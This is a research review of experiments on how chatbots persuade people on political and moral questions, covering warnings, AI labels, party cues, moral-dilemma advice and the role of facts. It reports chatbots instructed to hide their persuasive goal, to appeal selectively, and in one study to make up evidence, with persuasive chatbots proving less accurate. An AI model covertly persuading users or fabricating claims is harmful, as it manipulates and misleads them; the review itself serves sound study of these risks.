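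To see how people resisted, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. Each of 2,010 conversations went through about 60 comparisons. After the strong message, people wrote more and argued more, with little sign of extra dismissiveness, although the method measured dismissiveness less reliably. If they had simply rejected ChatGPT as a biased source, they should have written less or been more dismissive of its points. The result instead fits the idea that a threat to people's party makes them look for counter-arguments. It does not prove that arguing made them harder to persuade, because people whom ChatGPT had failed to convince would also have had more to argue about.

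Research cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison helps show whether 28 per cent is a lot. In some of it, policy information persuaded people just as well when it conflicted with cues from their party, so the messages did more than an ordinary party cue. In an experiment by Jin Woo Kim on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, a hostile setting halved the effect of information, from 6 percentage points to 3. The setting combined rude language with reminders of people's party identity.

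On all six topics, most academic economists agree on an answer. Someone can accept that tax cuts do not pay for themselves and still want them, so participants could change their minds without giving up anything they valued. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect similar results on other political topics, because the resistance came from the user and not from the argument. That is plausible, and a supposed bias might matter even more where no expert consensus backs the chatbot, but they did not test it. They also did not tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured the participants' own party, so the experiment cannot show whether people find a chatbot more persuasive when they think it is on their side.

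### A chatbot that speaks for a party

Kim and colleagues asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to each pick a political issue that mattered to them and write down their view of it. The chatbot then opened the conversation by saying that, from the viewpoint of many Democrats or many Republicans, it agreed or disagreed with that view. The researchers randomly assigned which party it spoke for and which position it took.

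The chatbots did not differ detectably in their effect on people's own positions. A month later, on a 100-point scale, people who had talked to a chatbot from the other party, or to one that disagreed with them, were within half a point of those who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. The margins of error were about 2 points, so a large lasting difference between them is unlikely.

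Feelings about the parties did change. Before the conversation, people rated their own party about 47 points warmer than the other one on a 100-point scale. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own party. These two chatbots also made people see the parties as closer together on the issue, by 9.6 and 4.6 points respectively. A disagreeing chatbot from the other party seemed to narrow the gap in warmth too, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly understood the chatbot's stance.

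Nearly all of these differences were gone after a month. The clearest exception was that people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as 3.9 points further from their party on the issue.

A disagreeing chatbot left people's positions unchanged in Kim and colleagues' experiment, whereas the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiment got many people to switch sides on immigration and the minimum wage. The instructions explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade. Kim and colleagues asked for a "discussion partner" that would represent a stance with short, respectful and well-reasoned replies, and did not tell it to win the person over. People in their experiment could also leave after a single reply, and they had chosen an issue they cared about, on which they were probably harder to move. The result is therefore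 poor evidence that a party label stops a chatbot from persuading.

The disagreeing chatbots' instructions included an extra passage stating that people exaggerate the distance between the parties and telling the chatbot to correct this misperception. Some of these chatbots' effect on feelings about the parties may come from that passage rather than from the surprise of meeting a fellow partisan who disagreed. The passage cannot explain the largest effects, which came from the other party's agreeing chatbot, because that chatbot's instructions did not include it.

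People's satisfaction depended more on whether the chatbot agreed with them than on which party it spoke for. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.7 to 0.8 points lower with a chatbot that disagreed, from either party, than with one from their own party that agreed. It was 0.3 points lower with a chatbot from the other party that agreed. Trust in AI fell most after the two unexpected combinations, a chatbot from their own party that disagreed and one from the other party that agreed. A company that wanted its chatbot to reduce partisan hostility in this way would have to accept less satisfied users.

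### Does it help to know that the speaker is a machine?

Another kind of source cue tells people whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system. If people discounted arguments from machines, the disclosure would also protect them from persuasion.

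Telling people that an AI wrote a message mostly doesn't change how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was almost exactly the same with the AI label as with no label, and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers deliberately chose little-discussed policies, so the result may not hold for issues on which people distrust anything that might come from the other side.

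Older research looks less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. But such judgements are a poor guide to how far people's opinions move. In another study from the survey, telling people that an AI had written some advice made the source seem less competent but didn't change whether they meant to use the advice.

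Results from studies of conversations conflict. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot dispute a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief with 955 people, and introduced the chatbot as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no detectable difference between the labels. The researchers never told anyone that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45 per cent of that group clearly took it for a person and 21 per cent suspected an AI, but belief change did not differ significantly between those who thought it was a person and those who suspected an AI.

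Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to work better in their Covid-19 debates, but the human label did. They suspect that people are wary of chatbots on health matters, which may explain the conflict, but their exclusions may also have contributed. They left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of everyone given that label. If those 87 moved no further than the control group, including them would lower the average effect under the human label from 13.8 points to about 9.3, not far above the 7.9 points under the AI label. That assumption is pessimistic, but the result could depend heavily on who was left out.

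*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the kind of notice the AI Act requires. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label throughout the chat. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98 per cent in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Labels may matter more on social media, where readers often cannot tell who wrote a post.

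### Warnings about persuasion

A third group in the same British experiment saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included the policy it would argue for, its method, and a direction to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, half the increase among people who saw no notice.

People who had seen the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported arguing back more, though they were not detectably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0, beyond the two required), so they did not protect themselves by leaving early. The transcripts from the experiment on partisan bias showed a similar pattern. Opponents of a policy argued back more than supporters did, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of the disclosure depended on people's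 initial view.

Such a disclosure requires honesty from whoever runs the chatbot, and a campaign that wants to persuade people covertly will not publish its instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence lesson in AI literacy, which does not depend on the campaign's honesty. They explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

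Two experiments tested this on 3,208 Americans. In one, a chatbot discussed housing policy, and the outcomes included which of two charities people chose for a $100 donation. In the other, it discussed one of fifteen questions from a long-running election survey, some of them plainly about values, such as whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. The chatbots argued against people's initial views, or for a randomly chosen side if those views were near the middle.

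Across both experiments, warnings reduced the shift by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 59. The general lesson alone reduced it by 46 per cent. Some people also read which way the chatbot would argue, but this had no detectable additional effect. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They measured it minutes after people had read the warning, but people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

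The general message about bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no detectable effect, although it was also a mild caution about AI. This may be because it presented bias as a flaw that developers try to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's lesson raised the possibility that someone had set up the chatbot to manipulate the reader. People may need a reason to suspect an agenda before they start to argue back. Timing could matter too. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who noticed a chatbot's bias resisted it more, but nobody had warned them beforehand.

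### Whether warnings also block accurate arguments

A warning that makes people resist every argument equally would protect them from manipulation but leave their mistakes uncorrected. The messages about partisan bias clearly had this drawback, since they made people less persuaded by a correction that the chatbot was instructed to keep truthful. The strong message also reduced people's willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD) and their general trust in chatbots (by 0.10 SD). Orchinik and Rand detected no effect of their warnings on trust in AI, but they left the effect on accurate or beneficial persuasion to future research.

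*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the closest test of whether accurate arguments persuade people less when they are warned of the chatbot's intent. The researchers had a chatbot dispute conspiracy theories with evidence, and told 132 participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 among 333 people who were not warned. After adjustment for initial belief, the difference was 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect either.

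The experiment was too small to show that the warning didn't reduce the effect. It could reliably detect only losses of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the effect. A loss of a quarter of the effect, like the one from the messages about partisan bias, would probably have gone unnoticed.

The table compares the protections. Where a study reports only points, the percentages are those points divided by the shift among people who had no warning.

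| What people read beforehand | What the chatbot argued | Reduction in the shift | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | For a policy | None | Up to about 16% |
| The chatbot's goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | For a policy | 54% | 35 to 73% |
| Chatbots can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Against people's political views | 46% | 33 to 58% |
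| AI can be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Against economic misconceptions | 2% | Up to about 17% |
| Biased against your party, strong message (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Against economic misconceptions | 28% | 16 to 40% |
| It will try to change your mind (Costello and colleagues) | Against conspiracy theories | 16% | Up to about 56% |

The warnings about persuasion cut the shift by about half when the chatbot argued about contested policies, and apparently by less when it corrected errors. This difference doesn't establish that warned people still accept good evidence, because the studies used different wordings, topics and chatbots, and the ranges overlap. None of them gave the same warning to people who then heard either an accurate or a misleading chatbot, so we can't tell whether a warning makes people more discerning or just more stubborn.

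People may not be able to be so selective. In the contest between AI models and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A warned person who cannot tell which claims are false can only discount all of them. On value-laden questions, even checking the claims would not be enough, because a chatbot can give accurate figures on defence spending but only those that favour one side.

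General distrust of AI seems to protect people only modestly from being persuaded by it. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the effect of accurate debunking grew by 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the chatbot still reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did.

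## Can a conversation with a chatbot change moral judgements?

A chatbot can change how people judge a moral dilemma, and part of the change can last for at least two weeks. It is less certain that their values change, because most experiments ask people again about the same cases they have just discussed. Dilemmas are still a useful test because they state the relevant facts from the start, such as how many people will die in the trolley problem. A chatbot that argues for defence cuts, by contrast, can persuade people by telling them how large the budget is.

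### Advice on the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can hit a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and recruited 1,851 Americans through CloudResearch. Each participant read one of two such dilemmas and a screenshot of one answer, credited to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser,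 and then gave a judgement without talking to a chatbot.

The advice influenced judgements in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, whether most people approved of pushing the stranger depended on which advice they had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no clear difference, although the moral adviser may have had more influence in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

When the researchers asked people whether they would have given the same judgement without the advice, 80 per cent said yes. That figure alone does not show that they were mistaken. Suppose 30 per cent of people approve of a sacrifice after reading advice against it, and 60 per cent approve after reading advice for it. The advice may have decided the answers of only 30 per cent, and in that case the other 70 per cent would be right to say that it made no difference.

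The better evidence comes from the judgements people said they would have made without advice. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these imagined judgements should have been about the same whichever advice people had read. Instead they differed depending on the advice, and in three of four comparisons they differed by about as much as people's actual judgements did. People were also more likely to think the advice had influenced others than themselves. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have judged the same without it.

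Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41 per cent) who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. They had planned this in advance, but people who take in advice may also be the ones it influences most, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the argument for the sacrifice influenced people, the argument against it did, or both did.

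The same three researchers then tested whether the reasons given for advice mattered. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), published as *Justification optional*, reports their preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Some participants read advice with an argument and others read only the recommendation. People accepted the advice just as readily without the argument, and this was also true when they were told the advice came from a moral adviser.

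The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Another possibility is that the reasons were unnecessary, because anyone who reads about a choice between one death and five can think of them. Neither explanation implies a change of values, just as someone who tosses a coin to settle a hard choice does not care more about the option it picks. The result may not extend to political issues, because a chatbot's arguments there often contain information that people did not have.

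*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which advice from ChatGPT influenced participants about as much as expert advice. But it did not affect every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant, and advice to take a small immediate reward had no effect.

### Advice that opposes a first choice

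People who ask for moral advice have often already formed a view. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) tested whether advice can still change their minds. In the last of its four studies, 356 people recruited through the university each faced four dilemmas: two versions of the trolley problem and two everyday choices about helping a neighbour or a homeless man. Participants chose an option, read two sentences of advice for or against their choice, and then marked on a slider which option they would choose now. The wording was the same whether the advice carried ChatGPT's name or the portrait of a supposed earlier participant.

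The table shows how many people switched sides when the advice opposed their first choice.

| Dilemma | First choice | Switched after opposing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Push the stranger | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Bridge | Do not push | 5 of 103 (5%) |
| Switch | Sacrifice one person | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Switch | Do not sacrifice | 12 of 91 (13%) |
| Neighbour | Selfish option | 17 of 48 (35%) |
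| Neighbour | Helpful option | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| Homeless man | Selfish option | 14 of 57 (25%) |
| Homeless man | Helpful option | 9 of 90 (10%) |

Overall, about 15 per cent switched. The figure was 13.1 per cent for advice credited to ChatGPT and 16.7 per cent for advice credited to a person, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Wolff did not check whether people had noticed who the adviser was.

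Wolff concludes that advice works best when it steers people back towards what society approves of, such as helping others or refusing to kill. The counts for three of the four dilemmas fit this, but regression to the mean could also explain them. Few people chose to push the stranger, and some of those who did may have been close to choosing the other option, so they might have switched on a second attempt even without advice.

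People who received advice supporting their first choice show roughly how much switching to expect without opposing advice. In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff's statistical model estimates that a typical person who chose the selfish option had a 93 per cent chance of sticking to it after supportive advice and 76 per cent after opposing advice. For the helpful option, the figures were 97 and 95 per cent. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), although it looks large. In the trolley dilemmas the corresponding difference was significant (p = 0.018), but the model's estimates are hard to rely on. It puts the chance that opposing advice would make someone abandon a decision to sacrifice a person at about 0.3 per cent, when 17 of 83 people did so.

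Wolff also argues that the slider ratings moved towards the advice even among people who did not switch. The ratings cannot show this because nobody used the slider before reading the advice. They also come only from trials in which the advice opposed the first choice, so everyone who read advice to be helpful had first made the selfish choice. These people ended up at about 65 on the scale, where higher numbers are more selfish, and people who read advice to be selfish ended up at about 20. Most of that gap reflects the two groups' first choices.

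Longer arguments appeared to move more people in an experiment at Kobe University. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults for their judgement on both trolley dilemmas. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against it, and the participants read the argument aloud. In the switch dilemma 32 per cent reversed their judgement, and in the bridge dilemma 37 per cent did.

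These rates are more than twice Wolff's, but the arguments may not explain all of the difference. The six-point scale had no midpoint, so a step from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. Reading an argument aloud to an experimenter also creates some pressure to agree with it. There was no control group to show how many people would have changed their answer anyway. Reversals were more common among people who had found the judgement difficult, but trust in AI made no detectable difference.

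### Chatbots with a moral theory

In all these experiments people read fixed advice, but Lyu and colleagues let people discuss twenty dilemmas with one of two GPT-4o chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from outcomes. The researchers also used a method called process dissociation to measure something more general than a verdict on a single case.

An ordinary dilemma cannot show why someone's answer has changed. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the example of people who become less willing to push the stranger when they are short of time. They may feel more strongly that killing is wrong or care less about the five lives, and their answers would look the same either way. In 2013, the psychologists Conway and Gawronski proposed using two kinds of dilemma to separate these explanations. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act breaks a moral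 rule but produces a better outcome overall. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act does more harm than good, so both the rule and the outcome count against it.

The method treats each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability U, the person decides by outcomes. If not, then with probability D the person follows the rule against doing harm, and otherwise accepts the harm. This gives two equations for how often the person rejects harmful acts:

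rejection rate in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

U is the proportion of congruent dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, minus the same proportion for incongruent dilemmas. D is the incongruent proportion divided by (1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in 90 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent of incongruent ones has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 and D = 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83.

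Now suppose this person rejects one more of the ten incongruent dilemmas. What it means depends on the congruent ones:

| Answers | Congruent | Incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| One more rejection of each kind | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| One more incongruent rejection only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

In the second row the rule has become stronger, and in the third the person mainly gives less weight to outcomes. The scores are coarse for any one person, since a single answer can change U by 0.10.

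In Lyu and colleagues' first study, 124 people on Prolific answered the twenty dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot, for two or three exchanges on average, and answered it again. Two weeks after that, they answered all twenty alone again. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that 0 is roughly the average over the whole study.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
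|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own theory and did not detectably change the other. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in D and 0.98 SD in U. Two weeks later, most of the difference remained, at 0.53 and 0.73 SD. These effects are large for persuasion research.

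The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. The rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.77 SD compared with this group, and the outcome-based one raised U by 0.67 SD. This time the rule-based chatbot also lowered U, by 0.75 SD.

The scores may be a weaker measure of people's outlook than they seem, because participants discussed the same dilemmas that the researchers then scored. A participant who simply adopted an outcome-based verdict on all twenty would reject every congruent harm, accept every incongruent one and score U = 1. A participant who adopted a strict rule-based verdict would reject every harm and score D = 1 and U = 0, whatever they thought about outcomes. That may be why U fell in the second study. Across the two studies, the researchers excluded five people who gave purely outcome-based answers, because the formula for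 D divides zero by zero for those answers.

The changes in judgement lasted two weeks, which Lyu and colleagues argue must mean they were more than surface compliance. Their persistence is evidence against mere politeness towards the chatbot, but participants were seeing the same twenty dilemmas for a third time and could have remembered what they had decided after the discussion. New dilemmas would have tested whether they had adopted a principle or only a set of answers.

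A smaller problem is that the control group had no conversation, so part of each shift may come from discussing a dilemma with any partner. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two chatbots changed people's judgements in different ways.

The researchers also did not examine whether the effects varied between people, so we don't know whether the outcome-based chatbot moved people who started out firmly attached to rules, or mainly those who already leaned towards outcomes. They could have used the baseline scores in the first study to make this comparison, though with about 60 people per chatbot it would have been imprecise.

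### From dilemmas to policies

The second study did include new material. After the dilemmas, people rated eleven proposed policies, such as abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists. Neither chatbot had been told to discuss politics, so any effect on these ratings would mean that a conversation about dilemmas such as the trolley problem had also changed people's views on policy.

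Lyu and colleagues looked for indirect effects, meaning changes in policy views that run through a change in D or U. An indirect effect is the chatbot's effect on D or U multiplied by the change in policy views associated with each extra unit of that measure. The rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.63 on the rescaled measure, and its indirect effect on support for abortion rights was −0.52 points on the seven-point scale. People must therefore have rated the policy about 0.8 points lower for each extra unit of D (0.63 × −0.83 = −0.52). By this method, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the eleven policies and willingness to vote for all eleven. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them.

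The first number comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation between people's D scores and their policy views, which other traits could produce. Conway and Gawronski found that more religious people tend to have higher D scores, and religion may also make people oppose abortion. If religion explains the correlation, a chatbot could raise D without changing anyone's view of abortion. An indirect effect of −0.52 does not mean that total support was 0.52 points lower, because the chatbot could have affected support in other ways, including through its effect on U.

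The policies themselves suggest another explanation, a general tendency to say no. Higher D went with less support for both abortion rights and compulsory military service, and for both gun restrictions and torture. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people who think in terms of rules avoid endorsing any change that might violate one. But D also rises when someone rejects proposed actions in general, and such a person would probably reject eleven new policies too. Tamura and colleagues cite research that treats a general preference for inaction as separate from respect for moral norms, but process dissociation does not distinguish the two.

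Ordinary chatbots may lean towards a moral theory too. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more outcome-based from one version to the next. The paper also raises the concern that chatbots could pick up a moral leaning from users and then reinforce it.

However, answers to test questions can be a poor guide to what a chatbot says in conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the choice directly to the model behind their chatbot, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. When the same model advised participants and suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It seems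 to have adapted to what each person wanted. People who talked to it donated the same amount, within the margin of error, as people who had no advice.

### A chatbot that always disagrees

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a judge taking a case in which a friend is the defendant. After each rating, participants spoke to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued against their rating, pushing for leniency if they had answered above 5 and strictness if below 5. For the other four, the control condition, it chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

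Ratings moved toward the position the chatbot argued for. Among 26 people who heard the case for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. Among 47 people who heard the case for leniency, it fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81.

Regression to the mean pushes ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments, because the chatbot always argued against the participant's first answer. Participants had thirteen seconds to give each rating, so some first answers were probably hasty. The control condition's average does not show this drift, because high first ratings fall and low ones rise, and the changes largely cancel out.

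In a supplementary check for this, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither set changed detectably over the five-minute conversation, but ratings of the discussed acts did. The differences were significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the effect includes any change that would have come from people thinking about the act on their own for five minutes.

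The check gives weaker support for an effect lasting the next two weeks. Control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly in that time, as expected from regression to the mean once people have forgotten their first answers. Ratings of the acts discussed with the chatbot did not change significantly. If they stayed where they were while the control ratings fell, the gap between the two narrowed, yet Teng and colleagues take the lack of significant change as proof that the persuasion lasted. They do not report a test of lasting change, which would compare the first rating with the rating two weeks later in both conditions, with similar first ratings in each.

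They also state that the effect grew stronger over time, but the averages for leniency do not support this once the control condition is subtracted. Control ratings went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38, so the effect was 0.47 points both immediately and two weeks later. Even this is probably too high, because these control ratings include the low ones that tend to drift upwards.

The claim of growth rests on effect sizes that appear to be mislabelled. For strictness, Teng and colleagues report an effect of 1.58 SD after the conversation and 2.27 SD two weeks later (2.07 in the abstract). With 26 people, an effect of 1.58 SD would give a p-value below one in a million, but the reported value is 0.001. The p-values make sense if the figures are instead the standard deviations of people's changes, in points on the scale. The effect sizes are then:

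after the conversation: 1.25 ÷ 1.58 = 0.79 SD

two weeks later: 1.48 ÷ 2.27 = 0.65 SD

The same correction gives 0.61 and 0.64 SD for leniency. These shifts are still sizeable, but they come from comparing each group with its own first ratings, and they show no sign of growing. For the overall comparison with the control condition, the researchers report 0.18 SD immediately and 0.41 SD later, but their test statistics imply about 0.49 and 0.31 SD. All of these estimates are imprecise because the samples are so small.

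Participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing or likeable than the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. But they did not ask participants whether they had noticed, and a person can see that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it pleasant.

### Changing a value or changing how it applies

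A person's verdict on a case can change while their values stay the same. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) describe a parent choosing between a promotion and time with the children. Concern for the children can support either choice, because they need both the parent's presence and money. If a chatbot persuades the parent to take the promotion by pointing to the children's future, it has changed how the parent applies that concern. If the parent comes to put career above family, the parent's values have changed, and we should expect different choices in other situations too.

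We can't tell these possibilities apart from a person's verdict on one dilemma. The trolley problem states all the facts, but people don't always believe them. Lyu and colleagues point out that someone may refuse to harm one person because they doubt that it will save the others. Advice that treats the rescue as certain could remove this doubt, and the person would then approve of the sacrifice without caring any less about the victim.

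The ratings in Hong Kong are even more open to this reading. Each act was described in a single sentence, and the chatbot was instructed in its system prompt to fill in what was missing. To make people more lenient, it was to bring up considerations such as pressure on the person, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. To make them stricter, it was to bring up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. Someone who imagines that the owner put pressure on a manager may judge the promotion less harshly while disapproving of favouritism as much as before. Many participants also became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on their initial ratings. A change in a single value, such as fairness, would not normally produce shifts that depend on how far each initial rating was from 5.

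Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. These ratings shifted slightly towards the chatbot's side straight after the conversation (p = 0.026), but overall showed no detectable difference two weeks later. If people had come to care less about fairness, we might expect them to want milder punishments, so the result fits a change in how they saw the case. It doesn't settle the question, because the chatbot had no instruction to discuss punishment, and Teng and colleagues note that people treat blame and punishment separately.

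Process dissociation comes closer to measuring values because it uses a pattern of answers across twenty cases. Someone who gives more weight to rules in all of them has changed more than their view of a single case. But the pattern would be convincing evidence of a changed value only if it appeared in cases the person had not discussed. The policy ratings were such cases, and the outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on them. People's values may still have changed, because caring more about outcomes does not necessarily lead someone to support a particular policy.

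A more direct approach would be to ask people about their general values before and after the conversation. Park and colleagues gave 121 people a standard values questionnaire, in which people say how similar they are to 21 short descriptions of a person with particular values. They gave it only once, to match advice to each person's values. Participants then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which adviser they would rather ask.

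In 40 per cent of choices, people picked the adviser that argued from the value they ranked higher but recommended the option that this value would not normally favour. This made it the most popular adviser, ahead of one that matched both their values and the expected decision. Park and colleagues did not measure whether any reply changed someone's mind, and they inferred the expected decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Still, the result suggests that people are willing to hear their own values used to support an unexpected choice, which a chatbot could do without changing those values.

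## What does the persuading: facts, moral framing or fit to the person?

Of the three, facts have the strongest evidence of persuading people, although newer experiments show that telling a chatbot to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. In the largest test with chatbots, those told to appeal to people's own moral values were less persuasive than those simply told to persuade, but they also used fewer facts. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

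The three explanations predict different results when a chatbot and its user hold different values. If people mainly respond to new facts, a chatbot can persuade them without appealing to anything they particularly care about. If moral language matters most, a chatbot should struggle to persuade opponents when it argues only from its own side's values, and do better when it argues from theirs. If fit to the person matters most, the chatbot should become more persuasive as it learns more about the user.

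### Facts

The main evidence comes from the three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They had 19 language models argue for political positions drawn from a set of 707, balanced between left and right. Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The plain instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could, and another was to lead with evidence the user was unlikely to know. Compared with a control group, the plain instruction moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale and the instruction to use facts moved them 10.6 points, or 27 per cent further.

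The table shows all eight instructions in the third experiment, which had 19,812 participants.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Factual claims per conversation | Points gained or lost against the plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Give new facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Argue like a professional debater | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Mix the other strategies freely | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
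| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Be as persuasive as you can (plain) | 4.3 | |
| Listen at length, then argue | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Appeal to the user's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |

Across the experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Chatbots that tried to show that others agreed made nearly three times as many claims as those given the plain instruction, yet persuaded slightly less. The share of neighbours who support a policy is a checkable fact, but it is little evidence of whether the policy is good. When told to use facts, Grok-3 also made more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 (35 versus 22) but moved people less (11.8 points versus 15.5).

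Further training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The trained chatbots made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. Most of the gain must have come from which claims they chose or how they presented them.

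Conversation also made GPT-4o more persuasive. A 200-word message from the model moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this result conflicts with a smaller study by Argyle and colleagues. A conversation lets a chatbot answer objections, but it also has room for more arguments than a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the larger shift.

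The more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, though. The researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It made inaccurate claims slightly more often than when it was simply told to use facts, but was no more persuasive.

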